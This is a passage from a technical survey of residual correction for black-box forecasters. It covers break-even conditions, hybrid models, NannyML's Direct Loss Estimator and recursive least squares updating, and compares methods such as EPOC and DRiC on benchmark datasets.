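$$\mathrm{Var}(E[e \mid Z]) > \frac{\sigma^2(p-1)}{n}.$$

With $\sigma = 10$, $n = 60$ and $p = 7$, the right-hand side is $100 \times 6/60 = 10$. The predictable part of the error must therefore have a standard deviation of at least 3.2, so that it accounts for about 9% of the total error variance. If it varies less, the average is more accurate even though the model's form is exactly right.

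In the shop whose forecasts were 6 too low on weekdays and 9 too high at weekends, the predictable variance is 45.9. A model with an intercept, a weekend indicator and five irrelevant inputs has seven coefficients. After 60 days, the expected results are:

| Correction | Coefficients | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1 | 147.6 |
| Weekend indicator | 2 | 103.3 |
| Weekend indicator and five irrelevant inputs | 7 | 111.7 |

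The larger model still beats the average easily, but its irrelevant inputs add 8.3 to its error. With just 28 days of data, it would beat the average only if the predictable variance were above 21.4, which is still true for the shop.

Only variation that the model can represent counts towards the left-hand side of the formula. The shop's interaction between rain and weekends, worth 90 in mean squared error, counts only if the model includes the product of the two. After 60 days, that extra term adds only 1.7 in noise.

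The formula slightly favours the model because it ignores the chance that the inputs in a short record are unusually hard to tell apart. For normally distributed inputs, the exact denominator is $n - p - 1$ instead of $n$, which raises the threshold in the example from 10 to 11.5. With only 20 errors, the threshold rises from 30 to 50.

Autocorrelation makes the effective $n$ even smaller. Kim and colleagues' ridge regression on six summaries of the input window had about 23 separate stretches of outcomes to learn from. An ordinary regression with seven coefficients and 23 independent errors would need a predictable variance of 26% of $\sigma^2$ by the simple formula and 40% by the exact one. Inputs that were tried and discarded also count to some extent, because choosing the best of many inputs also fits noise.

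Shrinking the coefficients lowers the threshold, just as adding only half of an average did. If every coefficient except the intercept is halved, the model beats the average when the predictable variance exceeds $\sigma^2(p-1)/(3n)$, or 3.3 in the example with 60 errors. Trees and neural networks have no simple equivalent of $p$, so the only practical way to judge them is to test them on held-out errors.

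### Gradient boosting

Gradient boosting builds a whole forecaster by correcting errors repeatedly. It starts with a constant, usually the average outcome, and fits a small tree to the errors. It adds a fraction of the tree's prediction to the forecast, then fits the next tree to the errors that remain. If each tree captured a pattern perfectly and the fraction were 0.1, 35% of the pattern would be left in the errors after ten trees and almost none after 100.

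A boosted residual model does the same with the black box's forecast as the starting point. Under squared error, fitting trees to $y$ from the starting value $f$ is equivalent to fitting them to $y - f$ from zero. The two are not equivalent under other losses, so it is useful that libraries such as LightGBM and XGBoost accept a separate starting value for each observation. When the trees are fitted to the errors directly, most libraries start from the average error. A model with no trees is then the average correction, so checking how many trees, if any, help on held-out data tests whether the errors contain more than a constant bias.

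Ordinary boosting fits each new tree to errors on the same data that trained the earlier trees. This practice misleads a residual model, but it works in boosting because each step is small and the modeller can stop when held-out error starts to rise. A finished black-box model may already fit its training data very closely, and its users cannot undo that.

### Hybrid forecasting models

Forecasters have also combined two kinds of model by design. Zhang (2003), in *Time series forecasting using a hybrid ARIMA and neural network model*, treated a series as the sum of a linear part and a nonlinear part. An ARIMA model, which forecasts a series linearly from its own past values and errors, handles the linear part. A neural network then predicts the next error from the last $q$ errors:

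$$\hat{y}_t = \hat{L}_t + \hat{r}_t, \qquad \hat{r}_t = g(r_{t-1}, \dots, r_{t-q}).$$

According to *Improving forecasting accuracy of time series data using a new ARIMA-ANN hybrid* (2018), Zhang's hybrid was more accurate than either model alone on three well-known series: sunspot counts, Canadian lynx numbers and the pound-dollar exchange rate. A later version by Khashei and Bijari gives the network the original data and the ARIMA forecast as well as the errors. The network then produces the final forecast, which no longer has to be the sum of the ARIMA forecast and a predicted error.

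Taskaya-Temizel and Casey (2005), in *A comparative study of autoregressive neural network hybrids*, found that such combinations don't always beat their parts. They tested models on nine monthly US series of retail sales and industrial production, forecasting the last 12 months one month ahead. The hybrid beat the linear model on six series and lost on three, but by their count at least one of its two parts beat the hybrid on five series. Where the hybrid beat the linear model, its average root mean squared error was at most 4% lower on five series and 11% lower on the sixth. On total retail sales, its error was 32% higher than the linear model's.

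Taskaya-Temizel and Casey attribute the result on the retail series to the linear model's errors being close to random. The network's predictions of those errors were less accurate than predicting zero, so the linear forecast would have been better without them. *Data-driven jet fuel demand forecasting* (2025), a case study of Copenhagen Airport, warns that this can happen when the first model leaves only noise. Taskaya-Temizel and Casey also suggest that the linear and nonlinear parts may combine by multiplication instead of addition.

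The network for the retail series was also far too large for its data. With 28 inputs and two hidden units, it had about 60 weights. The series had 120 months, but setting aside two years and allowing for the lags left fewer than 60 examples for training. Taskaya-Temizel and Casey appear to have chosen the network from 256 designs by its error on the test months. The hybrid lost the comparison even though choosing the network this way makes it look better than it would in use.

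More data doesn't guarantee an improvement either. Lian and colleagues added an LSTM, a neural network for sequences, to their four-coefficient volatility model. The LSTM's only input was past errors. Adding it raised the mean squared error from 0.305 to 0.359 and made the forecasts worse for all five assets. A separate LSTM trained on the original series had an error of 0.265.

The errors were nevertheless predictable. Errors six observations apart had a correlation of about −0.37, probably because the target covers the last six price movements, so a large movement raises the target when it enters the window and lowers the target when it leaves. A single coefficient on the error six observations earlier would lower the mean squared error by about $0.37^2$, or 14%, according to the formula for correcting with one past error. That would bring it to about 0.263, close to the separate LSTM's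 result.

The residual network's inputs included errors from that far back, but it still did worse than no correction. Lian and colleagues used the error on the training data, not on a separate validation set, to decide when to stop training, so nothing prevented the network from fitting noise. Their experiment is stronger evidence against fitting a residual model carelessly than against residual models in general.

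### Correcting a black box or learning from scratch

Someone with enough history could train a new forecaster instead of correcting the black box. Zhou (2026), in *Black-Box Assisted Regression*, works out how this choice depends on the quality of the black box. Let $f^*$ be the true expected outcome as a function of $d$ inputs, and let $\delta$ be the root mean square distance between the black box $f_0$ and $f^*$. The correction to learn is $r^* = f^* - f_0$, which Zhou assumes is smooth to degree $\beta$, roughly the number of times it can be differentiated.

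With $n$ noisy observations, the best error that any method can guarantee, measured as squared distance from $f^*$, is of the order of

$$\min\left\{\delta^2,\; n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}\right\}.$$

The $\delta^2$ term is the cost of leaving the black box alone, and the other is the cost of learning the correction from data. They are equal at a distance of about

$$\delta_c = n^{-\beta/(2\beta+d)}.$$

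If the black box is within $\delta_c$ of the truth, there are too few data to improve it reliably. If it is further away, learning the correction helps, and the guaranteed error no longer depends on how far away the black box is. The break-even formula for linear models has the same structure, with noise that falls in proportion to $p/n$. Here the error falls more slowly than that as $n$ grows, because the shape of the correction is unknown.

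The learned correction needs much more data when it has many inputs. If $\beta = 2$ and we ignore constants, $\delta_c$ with 100 observations is about 0.16 for one input and 0.68 for 20. Halving the error of the learned correction takes about 2.4 times as much data with one input and 64 times as much with 20.

Zhou requires only the correction to be smooth, not the outcome or the black box. Correcting can therefore beat learning from scratch when the correction is smoother than the outcome. Suppose electricity demand jumps at the start of every factory shift, and the black box reproduces the jumps but gets the effect of temperature slightly wrong. A new model has to learn both the jumps and the temperature effect, while a corrector has to learn only the smooth error in the temperature effect. If the outcome is as smooth as the correction, learning from scratch converges at the same rate,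 and correcting a poor black box improves on it by at most a constant factor.

Zhou's simulations show both cases. The table gives the squared distance from the truth.

| Inputs | Observations | Distance $\delta$ | Black box alone | Always corrected | Learned from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0.034 | 0.189 |
| 1 | 20 | 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.037 | 0.189 |
| 1 | 20 | 0.8 | 0.640 | 0.086 | 0.189 |
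| 1 | 20 | 1.5 | 2.250 | 0.146 | 0.189 |
| 20 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.248 | 0.263 | 0.489 |
| 20 | 100 | 1.0 | 0.994 | 1.026 | 0.489 |

With one input, the correction makes a nearly perfect black box worse and a poor one much better. With 20 inputs, 100 observations are too few to learn a useful correction at either distance. At a distance of 1.0, the new model has half the error of the black box, whether or not the black box is corrected. Zhou's full method is a simple gate that uses held-out data to choose between the original and corrected forecasts, but it can't choose the new model.

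Another approach is to train a new model that takes the black box's forecast as one of its inputs, much as Khashei and Bijari do with the ARIMA forecast. In the last row of the table, this lowers the error to 0.509, almost as low as learning from scratch. But with one input and a distance of 0.8, its error is 0.145, compared with 0.086 for the correction, because the model has to learn how much weight to give the forecast from 20 observations.

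Zhou's guarantees assume that observations are independent and that neither the black box nor the truth changes. Forecast errors usually violate the first assumption, which makes $\delta_c$ larger, so the black box has to be worse before a learned correction is worthwhile. Drift violates the second, and collecting more old errors doesn't fix that.

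## What the Direct Loss Estimator predicts

The Direct Loss Estimator (DLE) predicts how large a forecast's error will be, not whether the forecast will be too high or too low, so its output should never be added to a forecast. Jiang and colleagues instead use the name for a residual model, and they cite the documentation of NannyML, an open-source library for monitoring models in use, as the source of the name. But NannyML's developers built DLE to estimate a model's current accuracy before the outcomes are known.

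NannyML's *Estimation of Performance of the Monitored Model* distinguishes DLE from gradient boosting. Gradient boosting fits each new tree to signed errors, whereas DLE predicts a "directionless" loss, such as the absolute or squared error. Nuyttens's *Source code for nannyml.performance_estimation.direct_loss_estimation.dle* matches this description. Every loss in the code is positive, and it outputs estimated accuracy figures with alerts, not a corrected forecast.

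The survey's mistake is more in the name than in the method. Tedesco and colleagues' work on storm surges, one of the two studies that Jiang and colleagues cite in support, does correct signed errors. But a reader who installs NannyML on the survey's advice and adds the predicted losses to the forecasts will raise every forecast, including those already too high.

### How DLE estimates the error

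DLE trains a second model, which the developers call the "nanny model". To estimate the mean absolute error (MAE), it works as follows:

1. Take a reference period that has known outcomes and that the forecaster didn't train on. Compute the absolute error $|y - f|$ of each forecast.
2. Train the nanny model $h$ to predict this absolute error from the forecaster's inputs $X$ and its forecast $f$.
3. For a new period without outcomes, apply $h$ to each forecast and average the results:

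$$\widehat{\text{MAE}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h(X_i, f_i).$$

For the root mean squared error (RMSE), the first step uses squared errors and the last step takes the square root of the average. The nanny model uses boosted trees from the LightGBM library, with a separate model for each accuracy measure.

By default, the nanny model minimises squared error, so it estimates the mean loss in each situation. NannyML suggests minimising absolute error instead when a few very large errors make the estimates unstable, but the model then estimates the median loss, which is lower than the mean. For normally distributed errors with a constant spread, the estimated MAE would be about 15% too low and the estimated RMSE about 33% too low.

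*Inventing Performance Estimation for Regression* describes how NannyML's developers first tried to estimate the whole distribution of possible outcomes for each prediction, which would have given the direction of the error as well as its size. Their Bayesian models needed assumptions that didn't suit every dataset, and didn't always converge. Quantile regression was least reliable in the tails of the distribution, which mattered most for the estimate. Another method fitted a distribution, including its centre, to the errors of similar past cases, but it needed a lot of computation and was sensitive to the assumed shape. The developers decided that they could measure accuracy by predicting the loss directly, without estimating the distribution.

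### Two tests of the estimates

NannyML demonstrates the method on 10,000 simulated points. The input $x$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the outcome is $2x$ plus normal noise with standard deviation $x$, so the outcome is harder to predict when $x$ is large. The forecaster and the nanny model are both linear regressions.

| Region | Actual MAE | Estimated MAE |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ below 0.5 | 0.201 | 0.203 |
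| $x$ above 0.5 | 0.610 | 0.598 |

This example is easy because the expected absolute error is exactly $0.798x$, so a linear nanny model has the right form. The comparison also uses the points both models were trained on, although this makes almost no difference with so few coefficients and 10,000 points. The example still shows that a nanny model needn't be more sophisticated than the forecaster. The forecaster has already fit the line $2x$, so its signed errors average about zero at every $x$, but their average size is proportional to $x$, a pattern the forecaster wasn't trained to predict.

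Mazzanti tested DLE on real data from 21,263 materials. The main model predicted the temperature at which each material becomes superconducting from 81 properties, such as atomic mass. Mazzanti trained the main model on one fifth of the materials and the nanny model on another fifth, and used the rest as new cases. Mazzanti then sorted the new cases into ten groups by predicted temperature, so that accuracy would differ between groups, and found the estimated MAE "practically the same" as the actual MAE in each. The mean squared error estimates were also close.

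The grouping was meant to imitate changing data, but the change was mild. Mazzanti had shuffled the materials before dividing them, so the nanny model's training data included materials like those in every group, and the relation between properties and temperature never changed.

Mazzanti then trained the nanny model on signed errors and averaged the absolute values of its predictions. This consistently underestimated the MAE, and averaging the squared predictions underestimated the mean squared error even more. Even a perfect model of the signed error leaves out the unpredictable part, so for a forecaster with no predictable bias, the estimated mean squared error would be zero.

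### Why a predicted loss cannot be added

Suppose the forecast is 100 and the outcome will be either 90 or 110, with equal chance. The absolute error is 10 either way, so a perfect nanny model predicts 10. Adding 10 to the forecast gives 110, which is either exactly right or 20 too high. The mean squared error doubles from 100 to $(0 + 400)/2 = 200$. Subtracting 10 also doubles it.

More generally, let $a$ be the expected absolute error in some situation and $m$ the expected signed error. Adding $a$ to the forecast changes the mean squared error by

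$$a^2 - 2am = a(a - 2m).$$

This improves the forecasts only if $m$ is more than half of $a$, meaning the forecasts are too low by a large amount relative to the usual size of their errors. Someone who tries it on a forecaster that is nearly always too low will see the forecasts improve and may conclude that the method works. But a plain average of the signed errors would do at least as well there, and it would also work for a forecaster that is nearly always too high.

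Both effects occur at the shop whose forecasts are 6 too low on weekdays and 9 too high at weekends. The table assumes normal noise with a standard deviation of 10 and a perfect estimate of each average.

| | Weekdays | Weekends | Whole week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average signed error | +6 | −9 | +1.7 |
| Average absolute error | 9.4 | 11.0 | 9.8 |
| MSE, uncorrected | 136 | 181 | 149 |
| MSE, absolute error added | 111 | 500 | 223 |
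| MSE, signed error for the day type added | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Adding the absolute error happens to help on weekdays, but it pushes the weekend forecasts 20 units too high. The absolute errors are also nearly equal on weekdays and weekends, so they do little to show that the forecasts need opposite corrections.

NannyML's *Estimating Performance for Regression*, a tutorial on simulated used-car prices, does try to infer the direction of the errors. Partway through the data, the estimated RMSE fell from about 1,060 to 930, while the same measure computed on logarithms of the prices rose from 0.27 to 0.31. The logarithmic measure penalises predictions that are too low more than those that are too high, so the tutorial concludes that the model will underpredict more than before. But that measure also depends on the size of the errors relative to the price. If the later cars were cheaper, the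 errors could shrink in absolute terms and grow in relative terms without the model becoming more likely to underpredict.

### Whether a predictable loss reveals a correctable flaw

*When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) proves that, broadly, if a second model can tell where a forecaster of yes-or-no events will do badly, the forecaster has something to fix.

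A probability forecast implies an estimate of its own loss. If a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain and that is correct, the expected squared error is $0.8 \times 0.2^2 + 0.2 \times 0.8^2 = 0.16$. For any probability $p$ it is $p(1-p)$. If the true chance is $p^*$ instead, the expected squared error is

$$p(1-p) + (p^* - p)(1 - 2p).$$

The second term is zero when the forecast is right. Suppose a loss predictor predicts an average squared error of 0.28 for the 80% forecasts in coastal towns. The excess over 0.16 is 0.12, so $(p^* - 0.8)(-0.6) = 0.12$, which gives $p^* = 0.6$. It rains there on only 60% of those occasions, so in this case the forecaster can tell from the size of the loss that the probability is too high and should be lowered by 20 points.

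When the forecast is 50%, the squared error is 0.25 whether or not it rains, so this is the one case in which the loss carries no information about whether the forecast was right.

Gollakota and colleagues turn this into a general equivalence. A forecaster is multicalibrated if its stated probabilities match the actual frequencies within every group that a chosen family of tests can pick out, such as coastal towns in winter. A loss predictor that beats the forecaster's own estimate reveals a failure of multicalibration, and such a failure, weighted to allow for the blind spot, can be used to build a better loss predictor. Finding a useful loss predictor is therefore about as hard as finding the groups for which the probabilities are wrong. In their experiments, loss predictors gained more over the forecaster's own estimate when the forecaster was less well multicalibrated.

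The result also supports giving the second model new information. Gollakota and colleagues give the example of a hospital that uses a purchased model to screen X-rays and also has each patient's medical history. The model may be well calibrated for every group that the X-rays can distinguish and still be wrong for groups that the history reveals. In that case, the hospital can use the history to improve both the predictions and the estimates of their loss.

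The equivalence doesn't hold for a point forecast of electricity demand or sales, because a single number doesn't imply an estimate of its own loss. For a yes-or-no event, the probability determines the variance of the outcome, so an unexpected loss means the probability is wrong. Demand, however, can vary more on some days than on others even when the forecast equals expected demand every day. In NannyML's simulated example, the nanny model predicts the loss well, although the forecast has almost no bias to correct.

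DLE can also fail to find a pattern when the forecast has a bias that could be corrected. Suppose a forecast is always 10 too low on hot days and 10 too high on mild ones. The absolute error is 10 every day, so DLE finds no pattern, but a residual model that uses temperature could remove the whole error. The signed errors therefore still need to be checked, whether or not DLE succeeds. This is true even if the forecaster supplies a variance with each forecast, and so estimates its own loss. A loss predictor that beats this estimate may have found a bias, or the stated variance may simply be wrong.

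### What to use a predicted loss for

DLE is most useful as an early warning when outcomes take a long time to arrive, as with forecasts several quarters ahead or electricity figures that are settled months later. NannyML groups the forecasts into chunks (of 6,000 in the car-price tutorial) and estimates the accuracy of each. It raises an alert when the estimate is more than three standard deviations above or below the average accuracy of the reference chunks. Improvements can therefore trigger alerts too, as the fall in estimated RMSE did in the tutorial. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of medical model monitoring, describes a similar system that counts the cases with a high predicted error and raises an alert when their share passes a threshold.

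An estimate of accuracy can also prevent false alarms. NannyML trained a model of electricity consumption in the Moroccan city of Tetouan on data up to mid-October 2017 and applied it to December. Temperature and humidity, the model's two most important inputs, had changed enough to trigger an alarm in a system that monitors only inputs. DLE estimated that the MAE was still within its normal range, and the outcomes later confirmed this. But the test covered only about four chunks, and the model never got worse. A constant estimate equal to the earlier MAE would also have been within the normal range, so the example is no evidence that DLE detects a real decline.

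**Choosing cases to review.** A planner with time to check 5% of the forecasts can start with those with the largest predicted loss. *Regression with reject option and application to kNN* (Denis, Hebiri and Zaoui, 2020) shows that a model allowed to decline to predict a fixed share of cases does best to decline those with the highest conditional variance, meaning those whose outcomes vary most among cases with the same inputs. The threshold can be set using a sample of typical inputs, without their outcomes. For a black box that may be biased, the planner should rank cases by expected squared error, which includes squared bias as well as variance.

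If 20% of forecasts have a mean squared error of 400 and the rest have 100, the overall error is 160, and removing the hard cases lowers it to 100. Reviewing the hard cases may not improve them, because if their outcomes are just noisy, the planner won't predict them any better than the model did. NannyML's tool reports accuracy only by chunk, so ranking single forecasts requires training a separate nanny model with the same method.

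**Widening intervals.** NannyML draws what it calls "naive" intervals by adding and subtracting the predicted absolute error. With normal errors, such an interval contains the outcome only about 58% of the time. A method called normalised conformal prediction scales the intervals to reach a chosen level, such as 90%. It takes a separate set of past forecasts, divides each absolute error by the loss $h$ predicted for it, and finds the value $\hat{q}$ that 90% of these ratios don't exceed. The interval for a new forecast is

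$$f \pm \hat{q}\,h(X, f).$$

With normal errors and a good nanny model, $\hat{q}$ is about 2.06. A predicted absolute error of 5 then gives an interval of about ±10, and a predicted error of 20 gives about ±41.

*Uncertainty quantification via conformal prediction in data assimilation* (2026) gives the same formula and suggests training the second model on absolute errors from the training data. *Distribution-Free Conformal Prediction for Steel Fatigue Strength* (2026) warns against using errors from cases that the forecaster has already fitted, because those errors are too small and make the intervals almost equally wide everywhere. It instead computes the errors by cross-validation with five blocks. It also keeps the predicted loss at or above a tenth of the average training error, because dividing by a number close to zero would make the ratios extremely large.

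The 90% coverage is an average over all forecasts, so the intervals can still be too narrow in some situations. It also depends on new forecasts resembling the past ones used to find $\hat{q}$, which is often not the case in a time series.

All three uses work alongside a correction, as long as the nanny model learns from the errors of the corrected forecasts. After the shop corrects its biases, its average absolute error falls from 9.4 on weekdays and 11.0 on weekends to 8.0 on both. A nanny model trained on the original errors would keep predicting the old values, making the intervals too wide.

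### When the estimates fail

DLE cannot detect a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, because it receives only the inputs and the forecast. NannyML gives the example of a model that predicts heating energy demand from the outdoor temperature. If energy becomes so expensive that people heat their homes less, the forecasts will be too high, but the nanny model will still predict the small errors it learned when energy was cheap. Suppose a forecaster's errors average zero with a standard deviation of 10, and every outcome then falls by 20 while the inputs stay the same. The actual MAE rises from 8 to about 20, but DLE still estimates 8.

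An average correction, by contrast, would begin to remove this shift as soon as the new errors could be measured. But it can't react to unusual inputs next week, whereas DLE can predict larger errors for them if similar inputs led to large errors in the past.

Both the forecaster and the nanny model have trouble with inputs outside the range of the reference data. NannyML's example is an unprecedented, extremely warm winter day. The forecaster may extrapolate well or badly, and the nanny model has no past errors on such days to learn from. Because the nanny model is built from decision trees, it will predict roughly the same loss as for the warmest winter days in the reference data, so it may give no warning when the forecast is least reliable.

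DLE also needs the size of the errors to vary with its inputs. If the noise is the same everywhere, the best nanny model predicts a constant, which the average of past absolute errors can estimate without a second model. Measured accuracy also varies by chance when there are few forecasts. With 25 independent, normally distributed errors, the MAE has a standard error of about 15%, so even a perfect estimate of the expected loss will often differ from the realised MAE by that much.

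If the actual errors, once outcomes arrive, stay well above the estimated ones over many forecasts, the relation between inputs and outcomes has probably changed, and the nanny model needs new reference data. A residual model trained on the same period is probably out of date too.

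## Updating a learned correction as outcomes arrive

A residual model fitted once keeps applying the error pattern of the period it learned from. Suppose the shop's forecasts were 6 units too low on weekdays and 9 too high at weekends when the model was fitted. A cinema then opens next door, and weekend sales rise by 12. The weekend forecasts are now 3 too low, but the model still subtracts 9, which makes them 12 too low. The systematic squared error on those days is 144 with the correction and 9 without it. A 28-day average adjusts without refitting, because after four weeks it contains only errors from after the opening.

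The shop could refit its model every night on recent errors. Recursive least squares (RLS) has the same effect without storing the old errors, and its simplest case is the exponential average.

### From an average to a regression

Let $z$ be the list of inputs, starting with a 1 for the intercept, and let $\beta$ be their coefficients, so that the correction is $z^\top\beta$. RLS chooses the $\beta$ that minimises

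$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi^{\,n-i}\left(e_i - z_i^\top\beta\right)^2,$$

where the forgetting factor $\phi$ is 1 or slightly less, and $i = n$ is the newest error. Goel, Bruce and Bernstein (2020), in *Recursive Least Squares with Variable-Direction Forgetting*, give the update for each new error. It needs only $\beta$ and a matrix $P$, which measures the uncertainty about the coefficients:

$$
\begin{aligned}
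k &= \frac{Pz}{\phi + z^\top P z} \\
\beta &\leftarrow \beta + k\,(e - z^\top\beta) \\
P &\leftarrow \frac{1}{\phi}\left(P - k\,z^\top P\right)
\end{aligned}
$$

The second line moves the coefficients in proportion to the miss, the difference between the actual error and the predicted one.

When the model has only an intercept, $z = 1$ and $P$ is a single number. Then $k = P/(\phi + P)$, and the new $P$ equals $k$. Both settle at $1 - \phi$, so the update becomes $\beta \leftarrow \beta + (1-\phi)(e - \beta)$, which is the exponential average with $\alpha = 1 - \phi$.

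The first three days of the town's electricity forecasts illustrate the effect of adding a second input, which is +1 on hot days and −1 on mild ones. The versions with and without this input both start with coefficients of zero, $\phi = 0.9$ and 1,000 on the diagonal of $P$. The value of 1,000 means that almost nothing is known about the coefficients at the start.

| Day | Error | $k$, intercept only | Correction | $k$, with weather | Hot-day correction | Mild-day correction |
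|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday (hot) | +5 | 1.00 | 5.0 | (0.50, 0.50) | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| Tuesday (mild) | −2 | 0.53 | 1.3 | (0.50, −0.50) | 5.0 | −2.0 |
| Wednesday (hot) | +3 | 0.37 | 1.9 | (0.28, 0.28) | 3.9 | −2.0 |

On Tuesday the intercept-only version predicts an error of 5, but the actual error is −2, so its correction moves by $0.53 \times (-7)$, from 5.0 to 1.3. The version with weather has coefficients of (2.5, 2.5) after Monday, so it predicts an error of $2.5 - 2.5 = 0$ for Tuesday, a mild day. It misses by −2, which changes the coefficients to (1.5, 3.5). The hot-day correction is their sum, which is still 5, and the mild-day correction is the first minus the second, which is now −2. Wednesday's miss then changes only the hot-day correction.

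Each input added to the average makes it more of a residual model, but also adds noise. With a forgetting factor $\phi$, the noise term $p\sigma^2/n$ for $p$ coefficients stops shrinking as outcomes arrive, because the equivalent number of errors, $n$, levels off at $(1+\phi)/(1-\phi)$. With $\phi = 0.99$, $n$ is 199, so seven coefficients add about 3.5% of $\sigma^2$. With $\phi = 0.9$, they add 37%. Goel and colleagues report that the results are often extremely sensitive to $\phi$, and that users typically find a value between 0.99 and 0.9999 by trial and error.

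Forgetting can also erase what the model has learned about rare conditions. After 30 mild days in a row, the town's two hot days keep only 4% of their original weight. The next hot day's error then gets about 94% of the weight in the hot-day correction, so a single freak error would almost replace what was learned before. Goel and colleagues show that part of $P$ grows without limit when the inputs stop varying. They propose forgetting only in the directions where new information arrives. Fentazi and colleagues instead cap the size of $P$.

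### Every update uses old errors

The errors of an $H$-step forecast are all known only after $H$ steps, so an update at time $t$ has to combine the errors of the forecast issued at $t - H$ with the inputs saved when it was issued. For example, a 24-hour forecast issued tonight has to predict tomorrow's 3 p.m. demand with coefficients last updated using today's 3 p.m. demand.

Ignoring the delay in an experiment makes every corrector look better and also favours the wrong settings. The table gives the mean squared errors that Fentazi and colleagues report for single RLS filters correcting DLinear's 24-step forecasts of ETTm1, a set of transformer readings taken every 15 minutes. The uncorrected forecasts have an error of 1.534.

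| Forgetting factor | Errors used one step after the origin | Errors used once complete |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.581 | 0.585 |
| 0.999 | 0.528 | 0.559 |
| 0.99 | 0.421 | 0.708 |

The fastest forgetting scores best in the leaky test (middle column) but is the worst of the three settings in real use. A filter that adapts quickly gains the most from leaked future errors because they are close in time to the ones it has to predict.

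The exponential average benefits even more from the leak. Fentazi and colleagues highlight cases on the hourly ETTh2 data in which its error is 83% and 110% higher when outcomes arrive late. Their full results include a larger increase for ETTm1 forecasts from PatchTST, a neural network. The error there rises 145%, from 0.83 to 2.04, well above the uncorrected 1.14. Lengthening the delay from 24 steps to 96 lowers the error to 1.02, probably because 96 steps are exactly one day, so the average describes the same time of day as the outcome. A delay of 24 steps puts it six hours out of phase.

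On ETTh2, the extra delay increases the error. Fentazi and colleagues built a bank of six RLS filters with different forgetting factors, added the uncorrected forecast as a seventh option and took the median. Well-trained PatchTST forecasts have an error of 1.37 without correction. The bank raises it to 1.51 when it learns from errors as soon as they are complete, and to 1.75 when it has to wait 96 steps. They chose the median over the filter with the best recent record because, under delay, a filter that starts to fail stays in use until its failures become known. On ten-minute weather data with DLinear, picking the filter with the best recent record gave an error of 10.5, compared with 1.41 for no correction and 0.80 for the median.

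### Using forecasts that are partly complete

At 6 a.m., the errors for the first six hours of a 24-hour forecast issued at midnight are known. A corrector can learn from them as long as it revises only the remaining 18 hours. PETSA, the method in *Accurate Parameter-Efficient Test-Time Adaptation for Time Series Forecasting* (2025), learns from such partial outcomes. A fair test must compare the revised forecast with other forecasts available at 6 a.m., because it didn't exist at midnight.

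This early learning may do little to improve accuracy. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Principled Test-Time Adaptation for Time Series Forecasting*, point out that the six new outcomes are also inputs to the next forecasts. In their tests, later forecasts made without the extra learning were generally more accurate over the same hours than the revised early forecast. They recommend learning only from forecasts whose outcomes have all arrived. Fentazi and colleagues found a similar result for COSA, another method that learns from partial outcomes. On ETTm1, its error fell from 1.02 to 0.90 when a longer delay happened to switch off that part of its learning.

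Grouping forecasts into batches can reintroduce the leak. Suppose a method makes 24 forecasts of 96 steps each, one step apart, and then updates on all their outcomes before making the next forecast. The update uses 95 of the 96 values that the method must predict next. Wang, Xu and colleagues argue that COSA's published procedure allows this kind of overlap, but Fentazi and colleagues, who ran COSA's released code, describe its evaluation as free of leakage.

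### EPOC: a compressed record of the last error

Three methods published in autumn 2026 apply these ideas to forecasters that cannot be changed. They all learn from the original forecast's errors, but only once those errors are complete.

*EPOC* (Fujimoto and Nishi, September 2026) is the smallest of these methods and works in blocks of 24 steps. It describes each block of errors with a discrete cosine transform, which writes 24 numbers as a sum of 24 waves, each scaled by a coefficient. The first coefficient is proportional to the block's average, the second captures a rise or fall across the block, and later ones capture faster movements. EPOC keeps the first four coefficients and the block's last error.

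EPOC then predicts each of the four coefficients of the next block's error with a separate regression. The inputs are an intercept, the same coefficient of the last block's error, the same coefficient of the new forecast, and the last error. This resembles the earlier formula that combined a long-run average with a fraction of the latest error, but EPOC estimates the fractions from the data. It updates the regressions recursively after each block, and the weight on a past block halves every 128 blocks. It stores 57 numbers per series, which take up less than half a kilobyte, plus a small amount of data shared by all series.

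Fujimoto and Nishi tested EPOC on eight datasets: the four ETT datasets, one of household appliance energy use, and electricity meter data from three groups of buildings. They used DLinear and PatchTST as base forecasters, each trained in two ways with three random seeds, for a total of 96 conditions. EPOC lowered the mean squared error in all of them, by 15.4% on average. The reduction was 13.4% without the last error as an input, and 11.3% when EPOC used only the last error and an intercept.

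ELF is an older method that fits its own linear forecast to recent observations and blends it with the original. It achieved 19.3% but stored about 75 times as much. EPOC did worst relative to its rivals at the Fox building site, where it cut DLinear's error by 12% and ELF cut it by 26%.

### DRiC: one regression per series or one for all

DRiC, Fujimoto and Nishi's method from October, uses the same transform but does not use past errors as inputs. Its most accurate version has 18 inputs for each series: an intercept, eight coefficients of the new forecast, eight coefficients of the latest 24 observations, and the last observation. From these it predicts eight coefficients of the error. The observations matter because they show how far the series has moved from what the forecast assumes. Removing them lowers the average improvement from 14.6% to 11.2%.

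Instead of updating $P$, DRiC keeps two running sums, $G$ for the inputs and $R$ for the inputs multiplied by the errors' coefficients, which here form the list $r$:

$$G \leftarrow \phi G + zz^\top + (1-\phi)\lambda I, \qquad R \leftarrow \phi R + z\,r^\top.$$

Solving $G\beta = R$ gives the new coefficients. The last term in the first sum keeps the ridge penalty at $\lambda$ as the weight on old data decays, so the solution stays stable when the inputs stop varying.

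The local version keeps separate sums for each series, using 2.5 kilobytes per series. The global version pools all series into one regression with 42 inputs. On road traffic data with 862 series, the global version stores 19 kilobytes in total, while the local version stores 2.2 megabytes.

The tests covered the four ETT datasets and the weather, electricity and traffic benchmarks, with DLinear, PatchTST and iTransformer as base forecasters. The table gives the average reduction in mean squared error over all 126 conditions and for two of the datasets.

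| Method | All conditions | Electricity | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRiC, local | 14.6% | 14.4% | 13.0% |
| DRiC, global | 9.2% | 2.6% | 7.8% |
| ELF | 13.0% | 9.9% | 15.9% |
| EPOC | 8.5% | 7.0% | 2.5% |

EPOC's average is little more than half of what its own paper reported, which didn't include the electricity and traffic data. The global version probably does poorly on electricity because a single set of coefficients can't raise one customer's forecasts and lower another's in the same circumstances.

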